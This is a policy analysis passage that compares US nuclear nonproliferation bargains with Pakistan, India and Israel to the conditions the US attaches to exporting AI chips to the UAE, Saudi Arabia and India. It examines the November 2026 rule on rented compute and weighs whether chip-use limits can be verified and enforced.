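Defenders of Reagan's policy can credit the larger bargain with the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and with Pakistan not testing a bomb while the aid lasted. In 1987 the State Department argued that a hasty response to Pervez's arrest would weaken Reagan at a critical stage in talks with Moscow. When Reagan waived the Solarz Amendment, he said that cutting off aid was unlikely to achieve its nonproliferation aims and that Pakistan still honored some "crucial nonproliferation criteria". Even Pressler said that without his compromise, aid might have ended in 1985.

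This is a good argument for ignoring small breaches. Punishing Israel for Olmert's remark, or India for listing a fuel storage pool late, would have done more harm than the breach itself. But enriching uranium to 90 percent was a serious breach, because it gave Pakistan the material for a bomb. The strongest argument for overlooking it is that the Afghan war mattered more, as Reagan's officials believed. That is a reason for giving up the enrichment limit, but it doesn't show that the limit was working.

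Two officials at Adelman's agency saw that overlooking breaches would cause problems later. In 1985 Arch Turrentine wrote that lenient treatment of an earlier smuggler had signaled to Pakistan that Washington was "rather relaxed about their nuclear weapons program". In December 1987 Norman Wulf warned Armacost that without real nuclear restraint from Pakistan, the United States would probably be unable to sustain a significant relationship with it after the Afghan war, and Bush cut off the aid less than three years later.

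## Conditions for states and firms that enter frontier AI late

Most states and firms that enter frontier AI late want advanced chips designed by American companies, which they need to train and run AI models. Washington already attaches conditions to these chips. Its deals look more like India's nuclear bargain than Israel's, because the buyers want a continuing supply.

### What chip buyers have promised

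The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has the most detailed terms. In May 2025 it agreed with Washington on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a one-gigawatt data center that would meet "robust US security standards". The US Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* doesn't list those standards, but it provides for a joint working group to monitor progress. According to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*, the White House said the UAE would also invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as its own, and would protect American technology from diversion.

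In *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*, the Emirati ambassador said approved organizations would follow physical and cybersecurity rules, with regular audits, "third-party validations" and oversight by both governments. According to Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement*, American officials at the working group's first meeting called their commitments ironclad, including continued access to chips with "demonstrable security compliance". Neither side has published what would count as a failure to comply.

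In November 2025 the US Department of Commerce approved chip sales to G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips if it met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, would monitor compliance. The statement didn't specify the requirements. Two months later, a Middle East Institute policy paper, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), raised the idea of publicizing them.

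Both companies also made promises about China. Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, said he had given American officials detailed guarantees, including one never to buy Huawei equipment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025). The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025) reports that G42 had earlier won a partnership with Microsoft largely by promising to unwind its Huawei ties.

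BIS loosened the Emirati terms on 10 July 2026. The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) allows advanced chips to go without a license to the UAE's government agencies, the Emirati companies G42 and Core42, and eight American companies, including Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Other buyers in the country still need a license. Approved buyers remain subject to separate American rules on forbidden uses and users, and BIS has an export control officer in the UAE to watch for diversion. But the rule sets no security standard of its own for the approved companies.

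The approvals for G42 and Core42 expire on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise. Both companies will have to apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define this phrase. It could require a change of ownership, only a change of address, or something in between.

India has promised much less. In the Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026), India and the United States said they would "significantly increase" trade in data-center goods, including graphics processing units (GPUs), the main type of AI chip, and would cooperate on export controls. The statement attaches no conditions to the chips. India faced no American restrictions on buying them at the time, according to Business Today's *Geopolitics of GPUs* (2026). A separate statement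 from the same month, quoted in IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*, commits both countries to "pro-growth" regulation and trusted semiconductor supply chains.

| Buyer | Known conditions | Who checks | What ends the supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Meet American security standards, prevent diversion, match its data centers with investment in American ones | BIS, auditors and a joint working group | G42's and Core42's approvals expire in April 2027; government agencies' approvals have no end date |
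| Saudi Arabia | Humain must meet unpublished security and reporting requirements; it has also promised to avoid Huawei | BIS | Failure to meet the requirements, by an unpublished procedure |
| India | None specific to chips | Nobody in particular | Only general export law |

### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that couldn't import the best American chips could still rent them in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to address this, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of compute to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.

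Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000, so 750 such chips reach the threshold.

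The rule also covers chips after their sale. If a data center starts serving Chinese companies above the limit, its owner or operator must get a license. Data centers that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". BIS threatened countries that tolerate evasion with penalties ranging from import restrictions to a lower status under American export rules. It also began requiring licenses for most advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation said in Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* (2026) that the first four had served as transshipment networks.

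Like the mixed-fuel rule in India's safeguards agreement, a threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it. BIS combines the chip counts of "linked" data centers, which share work as a single system, but not those of separate ones. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips in each of 15 unconnected data centers, 10,500 in all, if none of those centers had much other Chinese business. The chips could run many copies of a finished model but would be poorly suited to training a large new one, because training requires chips to exchange data constantly.

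### No test and no declaration

Seismometers in other countries can detect a nuclear test, but an AI training run produces no flash or tremor. It uses a lot of electricity, and satellites can see a large data center's buildings and cooling equipment, but neither the power use nor the images show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

A limit on training would also restrict a late entrant to AI far more than a test ban restricted Israel. Israel and Pakistan could build bombs they trusted without testing them, but an AI company can't get a new frontier model without training one, unless it copies somebody else's. A ban on testing finished models would be easier to accept, but it would be a bad idea because developers test models partly to find out whether they are dangerous. The nearest workable equivalent to a nuclear test ban is probably a ban on releasing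 certain models to the public. Anyone could check compliance, but the developer could still use the models privately.

Israel's promise of silence applies even less well to AI. A government with a secret military model might accept similar terms, but a company has to tell customers what its model can do to sell it. Silence would also keep other developers and governments from learning about the model's faults. The chip deals nevertheless involve some secrecy. Outsiders haven't seen the requirements for G42 and Humain, so they can't judge whether the companies are meeting them.

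### Separating civilian from military computing

India's Separation Plan dealt with plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, but computation leaves no comparable material to measure. The same chips can process hospital records and plan air strikes on the same day, and the finished model can often do both as well.

The November rule is meant to draw a line of this kind by exempting "commercial recommender systems", which choose what online shoppers and social media users see. BIS thinks these systems don't pose the same threat. But a Chinese video company could in principle use its recommender system's chips to train a language model, and someone would have to look at the work the chips were doing to notice.

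Washington hasn't asked the UAE to separate civilian from military use. The July rule includes the Ministry of Defense and the armed forces among the agencies that can receive chips without a license. Inspection is also harder than in India, because the IAEA's list of Indian nuclear sites identifies particular plants, while the American list of approved Emirati companies has "[RESERVED]" where their addresses would go.

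BIS decides which Emirati companies to approve, which gives Washington one advantage it lacked with India. But the bureau must rule on each new request within 30 days, and it uses broad criteria such as American national security interests and the applicant's record.

### Reports and their readers

An AI entrant could report how many chips it has, where they are, who rents them and how much compute each customer uses. The customer list matters most for the November rule, because a data center in Abu Dhabi could account for every chip it bought while a Chinese company used a thousand of them from Shanghai.

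Cloud companies already keep much of this information because they bill by usage, so they could report it more easily than a state that has to measure plutonium. But a customer can hide behind a shell company, and the rule applies only when the exporter has "knowledge". According to Morgan Lewis, American export law defines that to include "an awareness of a high probability", so a seller can't escape liability by not asking. No such standard applies to the government, so if BIS receives a worrying report about a favored buyer and does nothing, it breaks no rule that the buyer's competitors or Congress could easily enforce.

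### What a cutoff can take back

If the United States wanted to take back what it had supplied, chips would be easier to remove than India's reactors but also easier to hide. A trained model could not be recovered, because anyone who has the file of its weights, the numbers set during training, can copy it onto a few disks. Returning the original would not show whether any copies remained.

Entrants don't need a supplier for open-weight models, which anyone can download. An entrant that wants a capable model rather than the ability to train one may already have what it needs. BIS included an export control on some model weights in the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule but never enforced it, and the November rule formally removed it.

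Supplies of chips and cloud access give Washington more leverage. A cloud company can end a customer's access within minutes, and chips wear out and fall behind newer ones. If the leaders quadruple their compute each year, an entrant that was level with them when its supplies stopped would have a quarter as much after one year and a sixteenth after two, even if all its chips kept working. Without new supplies, India would eventually run out of reserve fuel and its reactors would stop, but an AI entrant could keep using its existing models indefinitely. The penalty would therefore limit only the models it built next.

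The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has accepted this limit in practice. In guidance issued on 31 May 2026, it said that bona fide data-center operators didn't have to stop using chips they already had (BIS 2026). The November rule is stricter, but its threat to data centers that keep serving Chinese companies without a license also concerns future chips.

### If a buyer diverted 10,000 chips

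Suppose a buyer has 100,000 advanced chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them to train a model. That total is realistic, since the UAE could reportedly import 500,000 chips a year, with 20 percent (100,000) for G42, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The first chips arrived in May 2026.

Each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, but in practice achieves about 40 percent of that. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds. The total is:

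10,000 chips × 10^15 operations a second × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 operations

That is three times the 10^25 threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities. The buyer would cross the threshold after 29 days. If inspectors came every six months, as Kennedy wanted at Dimona, the buyer could finish the whole run between two visits and move the chips back to their usual work.

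The threshold is well below what the leading companies now use for their largest models. Taking all 100,000 chips for the same 90 days would supply ten times as much compute, but it would be hard to hide. Taking a tenth of them could pass for idle time or maintenance if the buyer reported only its average usage.

By comparison, a Chinese company renting just under 750 of these chips, the limit in the November rule, would need nearly 13 months to reach 10^25 operations. The limit is low enough to obstruct large training runs on rented chips if BIS can identify the tenants.

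### How imported chips free domestic ones

Imported uranium let India keep more of its own uranium for reactors outside safeguards. Imported chips can similarly let a country that makes its own chips keep more of them for uses outside the supplier's conditions, even if it never misuses the imported ones.

Suppose such a country has 20,000 domestic chips, each half as fast as an American one, and uses them all for banks, hospitals and universities. It then imports 10,000 American chips, agrees to use them only for civilian work under inspection, and moves the banks, hospitals and universities to them. This frees the domestic chips, which in 90 days can supply the same 3 × 10^25 operations as the diverted chips in the first example, even though every report on the imported chips would be accurate.

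Imported chips replace domestic ones less easily than imported uranium replaces domestic uranium. Programmers would have to rewrite software for a different chip, and slower chips with weaker connections between them make large training runs harder. But one shipment of chips frees domestic ones for years, while India had to keep importing uranium to free its own.

This problem mostly concerns China, because the UAE and Saudi Arabia have no comparable chip industry and so have few chips of their own that imports could free for other uses. Humain's promise to avoid Huawei also helps, because it keeps the company from acquiring a second stock of chips that American officials can't monitor. Fully solving the problem for a country with domestic chips would require counting all of its compute. This would be the equivalent of comprehensive nuclear safeguards, and no existing deal requires it.

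### Checking where chips are and what they do

Location checks are the furthest along. A server sends a chip a challenge that requires a secret key stored inside that chip, and times the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. The chip's owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. Servers have to be fairly near the chips to give a useful location, since a 1,000-kilometer circle around Abu Dhabi includes much of southern Iran. The method also fails if somebody extracts the key.

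Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software of this kind, which customers could choose to install. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress grilling* (2026) reports that Nvidia later said it would require some overseas cloud providers to track the location of their chips and would continue to check customers' sites. The announcement came in November 2026, shortly before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to face questions in Congress. These measures could expose smuggling, but they wouldn't expose the buyer in the first example if the 10,000 chips never left the building.

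Physical inspections have the same strength and weakness. If 10 percent of the chips are missing, checking 44 serial numbers at random gives a 99 percent chance of noticing, even in a data center with 100,000 chips, because the chance that all 44 are present is 0.9^44, or about 1 percent. But the inspector must be free to choose which chips to check and must arrive before anyone can bring the missing ones back. The visitors to Dimona had neither advantage. Even checking every serial number would not reveal what the chips had been computing.

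Only workload records could answer that. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
2. The developer keeps records of how it trained the model.
3. Inspectors take snapshots from a sample of chips and ask the developer to account for them.
4. They rerun parts of the training to see whether the records really produce those weights.

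If a snapshot matches no declared training run, the developer must explain the mismatch. Shavit and two colleagues tested ways to check such records on small language models in 2023, but nobody has publicly shown the whole system working in a commercial data center with thousands of chips. A government would also have to trust the chips to take accurate snapshots, and a company would have to trust inspectors with some of its most valuable secrets.

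*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, describes six largely independent approaches using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. They think states could eventually use these to verify rules on large-scale AI work, but say many of the technologies still have to be built or seriously tested against attempts to defeat them. So for now a supplier can learn roughly where a chip is and often who pays for it, but usually has to take the buyer's word for what it does.

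### The case that conditions can work

The UAE and Saudi Arabia depend on American chips more than India depended on American uranium. Few companies design competitive chips, and a buyer that wants to stay near the frontier has to keep ordering. Approvals that come in batches, or that expire, also let the United States review a buyer's behavior before sending more. The United States gave up that chance with India when the Nuclear Suppliers Group granted a waiver with no end date.

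Buyers and sellers have already changed their behavior to protect their access. Humain gave up Huawei before it received approval. Within about a week of the November rule, sellers of Nvidia chips were warning cloud companies not to rent compute to Chinese customers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia chip sellers warn neoclouds against renting AI computing capacity* (2026). The sellers stood to lose business by warning them, so they presumably took the threat seriously.

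The new penalties are also easier to use than those Reagan faced over Pakistan. BIS can delay a shipment, refuse one license, blacklist one company or lower a country's status, so it doesn't have to choose between cutting off all aid and doing nothing. The November rule also sets a number and a deadline, as did the Indian conditions that held best.

It may be easier to hold firms to conditions than states. G42 needs American customers, banks and partners, and it can change its owners if Washington insists, an option Israel did not have.

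### The case that they can't

The strongest reason to doubt that the American government would punish a buyer's breach is that it wants to keep selling and wants the buyer's investment and business. The UAE has reaffirmed a promise to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. Eight American companies have approvals to bring chips to the UAE, and a cutoff could hurt them as well.

Like Reagan's treatment of Pakistan, the July upgrade was partly a reward for help in a war. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. It also cites the UAE's commitment to preventing diversion, and the UAE may well have good security. But a buyer that gains better terms by helping in a war can reasonably expect some leniency while it remains useful.

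American approvals of chip sales to China also make it harder to persuade Malaysia or the UAE that renting out a few thousand chips to Chinese companies is intolerable. In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China. It now considers them case by case if the seller meets conditions that include independent testing in the United States and safeguards against remote access, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. A House committee found that the administration had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies in six months, as reported in Hindustan Times' *Trump administration approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD AI chip shipments* (2026). Selling chips to China under conditions isn't necessarily inconsistent with stopping Chinese companies from renting better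 ones without conditions.

The supplier's position also weakens over time. Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a fixed compute limit gradually allows more capable models. Chinese chips are improving, and each open-weight release gives entrants a model that a later cutoff cannot take away.

These objections apply less to limits on new chips and rented compute. Such limits have a good chance of holding for a few years with buyers that have no chip industry of their own, because BIS can count sales and block the next shipment. A promise about what a buyer trains, or how it uses the finished model, would be much less reliable until inspectors have a working way to check it.

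By 6 April 2027, BIS will have to either decide what it means for G42 to become an American company or extend the approval without deciding. Its choice may be the first sign of how firmly Washington will hold the UAE to its terms.
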